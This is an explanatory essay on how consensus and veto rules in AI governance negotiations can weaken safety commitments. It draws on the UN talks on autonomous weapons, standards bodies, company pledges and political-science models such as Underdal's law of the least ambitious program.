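# When multistakeholder consensus weakens AI safety commitments

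## What consensus means, and how to tell whether it weakened a commitment

Many AI safety rules and promises come from negotiations in which several parties must agree on the wording before anyone adopts it. When some combination of companies, governments, civil society groups and experts writes a text jointly, the negotiation is a multistakeholder process. Seeking agreement is attractive because people who have agreed to a commitment have less reason to resist it later. But a reluctant participant can withhold agreement until the others soften the text, leaving a commitment that requires less than some of them would have accepted.

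In September 2026 something like this seems to have happened to a draft United Nations agreement on AI weapons. US and Russian representatives removed safeguards from the draft, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet NV's summary of Washington Post reporting. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and documents it reviewed. This is decent evidence that the draft became weaker and of who weakened it, but much poorer evidence of what would have happened otherwise. If the safeguards had stayed in, the talks might have produced a stronger agreement, a stronger agreement that the US and Russia ignored, or no agreement.

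### Who writes these texts

The UN weapons talks are intergovernmental rather than multistakeholder. Companies and campaigners may lobby the delegations or attend, but only governments decide on the wording. The talks are still relevant because governments have negotiated by consensus for decades, and AI negotiators have inherited many of their habits.

Technical standards organisations do more detailed work, publishing specifications that a company can build to and test against. The main international ones are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees. Many of those experts work for the companies that will have to follow the standard. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards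 for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The members of an industry forum are companies, which write practices for themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such forum, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Governments also broker pledges. Officials invite companies to a meeting, somebody circulates a text, and each company decides whether to sign. The White House pledge of 29 September 2026 shows how informal this process can be. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape it before a lunch with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not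 sign. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed.

Real agreements don't always fit one category. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which makes it part diplomatic statement and part company pledge. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are even harder to classify. King Charles III convened the AI companies in Scotland, and a British charity then ran the confidential discussions that shaped the principles, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

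### One word, several rules

ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group concerned, reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The definition appears under *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, with a note that consensus need not imply unanimity.

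In ISO committees, it is mainly the chair who decides whether opposition is sustained, whether an issue is substantial and whether the objector is important. When the subject is frontier AI, a frontier AI developer is more obviously an important part of the interests concerned than a small digital rights group, so the same objection may count for more or less depending on who raises it. The wording also varies between ISO documents. In an older edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' procedural rulebook, consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections". On its face this is a tougher test, since opponents can get tired and stop opposing even though their objections haven't been resolved.

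It helps to set this beside the alternatives:

- Under unanimity, any single member can stop a decision. EU governments take most foreign policy decisions this way.
- Under rough consensus, the rule of the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that writes the internet's technical standards), a chair may close a debate once participants have answered the objections, even if some members still object.
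- Under supermajority voting, a proposal passes if a set share of members, larger than half, votes for it. Nobody has to judge whether an objection is substantial, because members simply count votes.

A single organisation may use both consensus and voting. ISO committees look for consensus while drafting, but the national bodies then vote. Under ISO's usual rule, a draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes computing standards, follows a similar sequence. Its *Guidance on Decision-Making* requires members to try for consensus before any vote, and requires a vote before the consortium approves a standard.

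Bodies that say they work by consensus can treat silence differently. In UN practice, consensus usually means that the chair adopts a text without a vote because no delegation has formally objected. A delegation that dislikes the text but stays silent lets it through, and a single objection can block it, so the rule is very close to unanimity. Josey, The Open Group's vice president for standards and certification, tells chairs not to treat silence as agreement or let others do so. But a lone objector has less power there than at the UN, because Josey describes a stable decision as one that lacks strong opposition from enough members to reopen it.

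The Paris Declaration uses "consensus" even more loosely. Its signatories list "three fundamental areas of consensus" from the day's discussions, including a clear regulatory framework and rigorous evaluation standards, but the phrase doesn't refer to any decision rule. The consensus was only among those who signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

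Readers can learn little from the label "consensus" about who could have stopped a text. It is more useful to look for veto players, members whose agreement the others need to change the status quo. Every government at a UN conference may be one. In an ISO committee, a large industry might be one in effect, but a single company usually is not. In a brokered pledge, a company can only refuse to sign, but if the organisers want its signature badly enough, threatening to refuse can have much the same effect as a veto.

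### Measuring stringency

The stringency of a commitment is how much it requires, how exact its wording is, and who checks it. Without such criteria, calling a commitment "weak" or "strong" is a matter of taste. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides a more careful scheme from international relations, which describes international rules along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to apply and interpret it.

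Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can be high on one and low on another. Delegation, for instance, is low where states have only a consultative body for bargaining, higher where an institution gathers information and monitors compliance, and highest where there is something like a court or an independent administrator. The scheme was designed for states, so it needs some adapting for AI. A company can also bind itself by contract, or through a public promise that a consumer protection agency might enforce. In practice, delegation by a company depends mainly on whether anyone outside it checks compliance.

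The Paris Declaration is a good text to practise on. Its obligation is low because it is a diplomatic statement and sets no penalties. Its precision varies from clause to clause. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the model operations they control. The clause is fairly specific about where this duty applies, since it expressly covers training and a company's internal use of its models. But it sets no deadline and does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism.

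The declaration makes a stronger commitment to outside evaluation in one passage than in another. The stronger passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The weaker one, addressed specifically to frontier developers, calls on them to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators very little access could argue that it already complies. Someone who scored only the stronger passage would judge the declaration to be stricter than someone who scored both.

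Scores can also change after the signing. The White House pledge began with no penalties and no timeline. Duball describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls; Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. In December the White House task force and the developers agreed on dates, according to LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. The dates make the pledge more precise, but it is less clear that they add to companies' obligations, since LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody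 knows what happens to a company that misses one.

The scheme's three scores, for obligation, precision and delegation, measure how hard a commitment is to evade but not how much it requires. A law could oblige every developer to send a regulator a one-page form each January and have an inspector check the forms. It would score high on all three and do almost nothing for safety. To find out how much a commitment requires, a reader has to compare the substance of the clauses.

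### Weaker than what?

Even with a perfectly accurate measure of stringency, a reader needs a baseline to tell whether negotiation weakened a commitment. The obvious candidates are the first draft, the existing practice of the most careful member, and whatever would have existed without the process.

A commitment can easily be weaker than its first draft but stricter than current practice. Suppose five developers and a ministry negotiate a duty to report serious AI incidents. The first draft gives companies 24 hours to report, but the adopted text gives them 72. The most careful of the five already reports incidents within a week, and the other four don't report them at all.

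| Baseline | Time to report | The adopted 72 hours is |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 24 hours | weaker |
| Most careful member's practice | one week | stronger |
| No process, and no law follows | no duty | stronger |
| No process, and parliament passes a law | 48 hours | weaker |

A campaigner who fought for the draft could call the result a retreat, an engineer at one of the four silent companies could call it a big step up, and both would be right. The last two rows depend on a guess about parliament.

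First drafts are the easiest baseline to use when they are published or leaked. Successive versions show which words were removed and, if the record attributes amendments, who wanted them removed. The UN weapons story rests on this kind of evidence. But drafts are also part of the negotiation. An author who expects cuts may ask for more than they want, so some of the later "weakening" may only remove padding. Or the author may start with modest terms that others will accept. Zuckerberg described the White House pledge as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". If he wrote the draft with that aim, he may have softened it before anyone else saw it, and comparing it with the signed text could show no change. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the Dumfries House Principles because the discussions were confidential. King Charles has acknowledged "robust debate, and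 on occasion, disagreement", but that doesn't reveal what the disagreement was about or who gave way.

Using the most careful member's practice as a baseline requires evidence about companies, such as published safety policies, testing reports and contracts with outside evaluators. This baseline comes closer to showing whether a text asks for less than some members would have accepted, since a company that already does something evidently finds it acceptable. But practice is only an approximate guide to what a company would have agreed to. Many companies voluntarily do things they would refuse to promise, because a promise removes the option of stopping.

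The no-process baseline, meaning what would have happened without the process, matters most for policy, but nobody can observe it. Duball presents the White House pledge as a continuation of self-regulation in the US. Without the pledge, Congress might have acted sooner, or the companies might have taken the same steps anyway, or taken none. We can't determine which from the pledge's text or its drafts. Better evidence would come from comparing similar bodies that decide by different rules, from following one body before and after it changed its rule, or from legislators who say on the record that they dropped a bill because a pledge existed. Such evidence is scarcer than leaked drafts and can usually be interpreted in more than one way.

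Critics often use another baseline without saying so: the text they would have liked. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both points may well be right, but neither shows that any signatory was ready to accept such limits, so neither is evidence that the need for agreement kept the limits out of the declaration.

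A text can also be weakened without a consensus rule. In May 2026 EU governments and members of the European Parliament struck a provisional deal to soften the AI Act and delay parts of it, which critics saw as giving in to large technology companies, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026). But ordinary EU laws need only a qualified majority of governments, a kind of supermajority, and a majority in Parliament, so no single government held a veto. Lobbying or a change of mind about costs can weaken a text under any decision rule. To blame consensus, one would have to show that some member could and would have blocked stronger wording, and that the others would have adopted that wording without the threat of a veto. In the UN weapons talks, the two governments that took the safeguards out are named in the reporting,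 but it is harder to find out how many of the others would have voted to keep them.

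## Why a veto pulls a text toward the least willing member

Requiring everyone's agreement is likely to weaken a text, because the member that wants the least can refuse anything it likes less than the current situation. The others must then choose between a text this member will tolerate and no text at all. This effect is hard to confirm from negotiation records, which rarely show what the members would have adopted if nobody had a veto.

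Political scientists know this argument as the law of the least ambitious program. Arild Underdal proposed it in 1980, in a book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. He expected states to adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" when regulation requires the agreement of all significant parties and states judge it purely on its own merits. The quotation appears in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, a 2006 article by Hovi and Sprinz that also describes cases the law gets wrong.

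Underdal assumed that most international decisions are negotiated agreements, which usually need the consent of every state they will apply to. He also assumed that states choose their positions by weighing the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own gains and losses. He knew these were simplifications, and he accepted that arguments, payments or political pressure can move a reluctant state. He still thought opponents had the easier job, because they can block a new rule just by refusing, while its supporters have to convince everybody.

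In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force although the US had repudiated it. The White House pledge of September 2026 also went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon, so neither company was pivotal, though either may have influenced the wording.

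George Tsebelis developed a related theory, based on veto players, to compare national political systems. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) uses the term "winset" for all the outcomes that could replace the status quo. Here, those are the texts that every veto player prefers to the status quo. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it the same size, but never enlarge it. The winset also tends to be smaller when the veto players want very different things.

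Underdal expected the least ambitious proposal to win, while Tsebelis expects the status quo to be hard to change, whether it is weak or strict.

### Five members on one scale

Suppose five members, A to E, are negotiating how much testing a company must do before it releases a model. The possible texts range from 0 (no testing) to 10 (the most anyone has proposed), and the status quo is 1. The members' preferred levels are 2 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C, 8 for D and 9 for E. Each prefers whichever text is closer to its own level. Tsebelis (2000) makes the same assumption in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*.

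A is one point away from the status quo, so it will accept a text up to 3, one point above its own level. (A is indifferent at exactly 3, which the example counts as acceptance.) B is three points away and will accept anything up to 7. C, D and E would accept even a 10. Under unanimity, then, the most demanding text that can pass is 3, although the other four members would have accepted 7.

Small changes to the set-up have quite different effects:

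| Situation | Most demanding text that can pass |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, status quo at 1 | 3 |
| Four votes out of five are enough | 7 |
| A leaves, and the other four need unanimity | 7 |
| B, C and D leave, and A and E need unanimity | 3 |
| A sixth member joins with a preferred level of 1.5 | 2 |
| Unanimity, status quo at 0 | 4 |

Letting A leave produces the same text as outvoting it, but the text no longer covers A. If A is the company whose testing most worried the others, they may have gained very little. The climate policy scholar David Victor thinks the trade is often worth making. In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (2006), he argues that overcoming Underdal's law requires agreements with fewer, carefully chosen countries.

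B, C and D make no difference under unanimity, because any text above the status quo that both A and E accept will also suit everyone between them. Tsebelis says the outer players "absorb" the ones in between. So the number of members is a poor guide to how much a veto will constrain a group. A forum of fifty companies with similar views could agree on more than two companies with very different ones. A new member weakens the strongest text the group can agree on only if it is less willing than A.

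In the last row, a weaker status quo allows a stricter text because A does want some testing. If the alternative is no testing at all, A gains more from an agreement, so it will accept stricter terms to get one.

The figures in the table are only ceilings. Under unanimity with the status quo at 1, any text above 1 and up to 3 can pass, and the outcome depends on who makes the proposal. If E can make a final offer that the others must accept or reject, it will propose 3. If A makes the final offer, it will propose 2, the level it wants, and the others will accept because they prefer 2 to 1. A could do the same under the four-out-of-five rule, so abolishing the veto makes stricter texts possible but doesn't guarantee one.

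The order of voting can matter too. Hovi and Sprinz give an example with two members and two proposals, and the same logic applies here. When the only texts on the table are 2 and the stricter 2.5, A can block 2.5 if the group votes on it first, knowing that the others will then accept 2. If the group votes on 2 first, E can block it, and A will then accept 2.5 because it prefers 2.5 to the status quo. In this case the chair's choice of order changes the result by only half a point, because A's veto leaves so little to choose from.

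### A veto can also protect a strict rule

If the status quo is 5 instead and everything else stays the same, A and B want a weaker rule, while C, D and E want a stricter one. Under unanimity nothing can pass, because every change makes someone worse off. The four-out-of-five rule also blocks any change, because neither side has four votes. A simple majority could raise the rule as far as 7.

Now that the status quo is 5, E can stop A from going back to 3, just as A could stop the others from going above 3 when the status quo was 1. Hovi and Sprinz describe this as a transfer of the final word from the least enthusiastic party to the most enthusiastic one. One of their examples is the UN sanctions on Iraq. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions in 1990, but lifting them required another Council decision, so any permanent member could then keep them in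 place.

In the European Union, some governments tried to weaken an existing arrangement and failed because others could veto the change. In the late 1980s, the European Court of Justice had made it easier for people to enforce their rights under European law in national courts. At treaty negotiations in 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by the UK proposed limiting the Court's powers. This was the least ambitious proposal on the table, but it failed because treaty changes needed unanimity and the UK came nowhere close to getting it.

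Tsebelis finds the same pattern in public budgets. He argues that governments with several veto players keep doing what they were doing before, so Italy continued to run high deficits while Switzerland continued to run low ones. Many economists had argued instead that such governments run larger deficits.

Because a veto can also block repeal, supporters of strict AI rules have a reason to value vetoes once a good rule exists, and opponents have a reason to fight harder at the start. If A expects never to be able to repeal a rule, it may reject even a text at 3, or insist on an expiry date.

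Unanimity causes a further problem when the subject changes quickly. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whose work Hovi and Sprinz discuss, pointed out that policies tend to become outdated as circumstances change, but under unanimity a single member that still likes the old policy can keep it in place. He called this the joint decision trap. A testing rule that names particular tests could fall into this trap. It might be a 5 when the members adopt it and much closer to a 2 after several generations of models, when A would be the one defending it.

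A veto protects a rule only if the rule continues when talks fail. Hovi and Sprinz distinguish this situation from one where each party goes back to deciding for itself if there is no agreement. Underdal's law assumes the second situation, so it fits talks about a new agreement better than talks about changing an old one. Voluntary company pledges have features of both. E may be able to block an amendment that weakens the pledge, but if A can withdraw, E's veto protects little more than the wording.

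### The cost of waiting

A veto can also delay a text that everyone would eventually accept. Formal standards have often taken years to develop, and the IEC's annual report for 1991 gave a mean of 87 months. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), who cite that figure in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, offer an explanation for such delays by modeling consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives up.

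In the model, two sponsors each have a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. They can't compromise or pay each other. The game ends when one concedes. If the winning proposal has quality q, its sponsor receives W × q and the loser receives L × q, where W is larger than L. Both sponsors would rather have either proposal than nothing, so both lose by waiting. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, which is zero when the sponsors don't care whose proposal wins.

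A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out for longer. In equilibrium, a sponsor with quality q concedes at the time

t(q) = (v/r) × log(μ/K(q))

Here r is the rate at which the sponsors discount the future, μ is the average quality of a proposal, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by proposals of quality q or higher. Because the concession time rises with quality, the sponsor of the weaker proposal always gives up first.

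This is an argument for consensus, because the better proposal wins in the model even though neither side can verify the quality of the other's. There is almost no delay when vested interest (v) is low, and none when v is zero.

But the loss grows quickly with vested interest. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When the weaker sponsor concedes, the share of the original value that remains is (1 − q²)^v, where q is the quality of the weaker proposal and v is the level of vested interest.

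| Quality of the weaker proposal | Value left if the winner gets twice the loser's share (v = 1) | Value left if the winner gets four times the loser's share (v = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 5% |

The worst waste occurs when both proposals are good, because the sponsors then fight for a long time over a small difference in quality when they would have done better to toss a coin at the beginning.

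Farrell and Simcoe find that it often works best to let the sponsors hold out for a while and then have a neutral participant choose at random. In the example with v = 1, the best time to step in is when every sponsor with a quality below one third would have conceded. By then, delay has used up about 11% of the value. With stronger vested interests, the neutral participant should step in earlier. In a real committee, this role could go to a member with no product at stake who holds the deciding vote, or to a government agency that will make the choice itself if the industry misses a deadline.

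Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that their model makes consensus look better by assuming that a firm's patience depends only on the quality of its proposal. Small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a large firm may win by waiting even if its proposal is worse.

In the model, both sides lose while they wait. In AI safety talks, however, a developer that is content with having no rule loses nothing by waiting and can keep releasing models. The most patient participant could then be the one that least wants an agreement. If so, delay can also weaken the text, because the others may give up strict clauses just to finish.

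### What happened at the Internet Engineering Task Force

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Timothy Simcoe (2010) used the public archives of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to test whether commercial conflict slows consensus. He examined 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, when the internet turned from a mainly academic network into a very large business. People from private-sector organisations made up about half of IETF participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001.

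For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on its email list with a commercial address (.com or .net). He took a higher ratio as a sign that the group's work was closer to the market, where companies have more to gain or lose from the choice of standard.

Commercial groups might also be slow for other reasons, such as working on harder technical problems. To account for this, Simcoe compared the two kinds of document that IETF groups publish. Standards specify what developers must do to be compatible. The other documents only provide information or describe experiments, and the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Both kinds go through the same publication process, often in the same group. If technical difficulty or a slow chair caused the delays, the other documents should have slowed down too.

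As the commercial share rose, standards took longer, while the time for other documents hardly changed. In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change for the other documents. The commercial share grew by about 30 points, which implies roughly eight extra months. The average standard took 774 days from first draft to last. Simcoe's other methods gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

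The effect was larger where companies had more at stake. It was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, where firms were developing new products, and weak or absent in the more settled network layers underneath.

Simcoe also found that the gap in delay between standards and other documents was about five months wider when the authors included academics or people from non-profits. He suggests that they had less to bargain with. A large technology company can license a patent or give way in another committee, while a university researcher usually cares about only one or two standards. The estimate is less certain when the comparison is limited to documents from the same working group, but it still suggests that independent experts may have a hard time negotiating with companies.

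This is good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees down, even under the IETF's rough consensus, where no single member has a formal veto. But it doesn't show that the committees produced weaker standards, because Simcoe didn't measure stringency. In his model, longer bargaining can produce a better standard, since the technology improves while the members argue. Internet companies also need a common standard to connect to each other, whereas AI developers can sell their models without a common safety rule, so they are under less pressure to settle.

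### When the prediction fails

Hovi and Sprinz accept that Underdal's law fits many cases, but they think people apply it too widely. The most obvious exception is a body that decides by majority vote. In the late 1980s, European governments' talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars while unanimity applied. After the rule changed to majority voting, the governments agreed on an ambitious standard, although other factors helped. Tsebelis credits the same rule change, which took effect in 1987, with helping the EU introduce hundreds of pieces of legislation and complete its single market within five years. The governments that accepted majority voting presumably wanted a single market already, so the new rule probably explains only part of this progress.

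Even where the rules allow majority voting, a member may have something close to a veto if the others are reluctant to outvote it. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental agreements. The formal rule was unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but the parties used one or the other in 79%. Qualified majority voting was the formal rule in 22% of cases but was used in only 8%.

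The prediction also changes if failure to agree would bring something other than the present situation. Suppose the five members all expect parliament to impose a rule at 10 if they reach no agreement. Even E finds that too strict. The texts that everyone prefers to a 10 now run from 8 upwards, and A has no reason to veto an 8 because the alternative is worse.

Payments can have a similar effect. Suppose the members could convert points on the scale into money. If the text moved from 3 to 5, A would lose two points, B would be no worse off, and C, D and E would gain two points each. Those three could pay A for its loss and still come out ahead. Underdal's law does not account for such deals if it treats each member's position as fixed.

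The veto had a less direct effect in a real case from the 1980s, when European governments negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants. The UK was the least ambitious government and had a veto, but it eventually made concessions after other governments isolated it by compensating its allies. Hovi and Sprinz conclude that it matters whether an isolated government is willing to keep insisting. Some governments may find this easier than others, and a company that cares about its reputation might find it hard.

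Standards bodies make much less use of payments. Farrell and Simcoe point out that consumers seldom take part, so competition authorities might object if companies paid each other to accept a standard. Payments could also encourage companies to submit poor proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them. Trading votes across issues is difficult for a different reason, because a member that gives way today may be unable to enforce a promise of support next year.

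Neither theory is much use for predicting the result where members can reliably link issues. Underdal's law applies only when the parties judge each measure on its own merits. Tsebelis leaves vote-trading out of his theory because almost any outcome could become acceptable as part of some trade. This is a large gap for AI. A company might accept more testing in exchange for protection from lawsuits, and nobody could predict that from its views on testing alone.

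Persuading A can raise the ceiling considerably. If new evidence about a danger moves A's preferred level from 2 to 3, the ceiling rises from 3 to 5. If it moves A to 4, the ceiling rises to 7. Each point that A moves lets the text be two points stronger, at least until someone else becomes the least willing member. Persuading E to want a 10 would not raise the ceiling, because E is not the least willing member.

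Finally, members may not know what their interests are. Suppose the five must agree on a text before they learn which position, A to E, each will hold, and each thinks all five are equally likely. A text at 3 would be an average of 3.2 points from a member's eventual preferred level, compared with 2.4 points for a text at 7, so all five would choose the text at 7. Farrell and Simcoe reach a related conclusion about procedures. Sponsors who know their proposals are good will oppose settling a deadlock at random, but they might well have accepted that rule before they knew whether their proposals were good.

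AI developers are in something like this position when they discuss systems that nobody has built yet, since few of them can be sure who will be ahead or which safeguards will be expensive. This is a reason to negotiate early. But uncertainty could also make a cautious company demand vague wording or a right to withdraw. The advantage of early agreement also lasts only if members cannot easily back out, because the company that finds out it is A will want to reopen the text.

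## Blocking and threats to leave in three negotiations

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia could block stronger wording by refusing to agree to it. The US did not have that power when the Council of Europe drafted its AI convention, nor did the advertising industry when a web standards group tried to limit online tracking. Their influence depended on the other participants wanting to keep them involved. All three negotiations produced less than many participants wanted, but it is harder to show that another decision rule would have produced more, because a government can decline to join a treaty that others adopt and a company can ignore a voluntary standard.

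### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, autonomous weapons can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. An attempt to agree on a ban failed in 2021. The US, Russia, the UK, India and Israel were among the opponents, according to *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021).

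In 2023 the parties agreed to ask a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the main question about its "nature" was whether it would be legally binding. A government that opposed a treaty could therefore help write the text without conceding that there should be one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

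Support for turning this text into a treaty or some other instrument grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). bdnews24 (2026) reported in March that Russia, the US and others opposed new binding rules and argued that existing law was enough.

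#### The wording on human control

The hardest question was how much control a human must have over the weapon. Most governments came to accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already requires such control. The US called it useful guidance on how to comply with the law but denied that it was a legal requirement. Bruun and colleagues also record that India and Israel worried about whether the phrase would apply to design as well as use.

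The wording changed several times:

- In November 2024 the draft prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A draft from early 2025 still paired a duty to ensure control with a prohibition, as the campaign group Article 36 (2025) noted with approval.
- By December 2025 the prohibition had gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described human judgement and control as "needed" to comply with the law, and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it.
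- By July 2026 the draft again had language on predictability and reliability, which the December version had left out. The ICRC (2026) commented on this draft before the final session.
- At the final session, which ended on 4 September 2026, "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment".

Under the December draft, unlike the earlier ones, a weapon would not be illegal just because nobody could adequately control it. A critic would have to show that the weapon broke some other rule, for example because its users could not limit its effects as the law requires. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition. It also objected to the removal of a clause requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using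 it.

Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had also moved the passage on human control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons. The change fits the US position better than the Austrian one, since the text no longer presents human control as an existing legal requirement, but this doesn't prove that the US asked for the change.

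The September change in word order is harder to assess. "Human" no longer comes before "control", so a reader could take the new phrase to allow control by a machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one, believing the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

#### The last day in September

The US and Russia removed safeguards from the September draft that required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and humans to review targets picked by AI before a strike. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary of the Washington Post investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the session was closed, the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. Tan also reports that the US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers,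 and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, writes that the revisions came in the final 15 hours.

How much the text lost depends on the draft it is compared with. The words "predictable" and "reliable" were missing in December 2025 and had returned by July, so deleting them in September reversed a recent addition. The December draft did include "due regard for ethical considerations", so losing the ethics language weakened the text compared with both earlier versions.

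According to Tan, some of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions already in a 2023 Pentagon directive, including checks that rely on human judgement. But President Trump had ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not published the new version by late September, so the US may have been protecting its freedom to change the policy.

Turkey, like the US and Russia, wanted a modest text. On the last day it set out its conditions for joining consensus, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It understood the references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standard, and said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. If the US and Russia had accepted stronger language, Turkey might have objected instead.

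Not every late change narrowed the text. Earlier drafts covered only weapons whose components were "functionally integrated", while the adopted report refers to components "operating together". The chair said the two phrases meant the same thing, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover sensors and other parts of a network that are only loosely connected to a weapon.

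The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress governments had made but still gave them "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted a draft a year earlier. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) also reports that 163 countries had just voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing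 to a treaty* (2026) reports that the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed Schialer's 2028 deadline early in the week, but almost every new version of the text shown on screen was weaker than the last. The sequence below comes from Løvold's account of the conference, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty, and some details come from corridor conversations, but the account describes the changes in wording specifically enough for other delegates to dispute them.

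| Time | What the conference would ask for |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
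| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 the majority had already given up its demand for a treaty, since the text no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were dropped. Its head of delegation is said to have claimed that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Such a claim is useful to a negotiator whether or not it is true, because the other delegates cannot argue directly with the government in Moscow.

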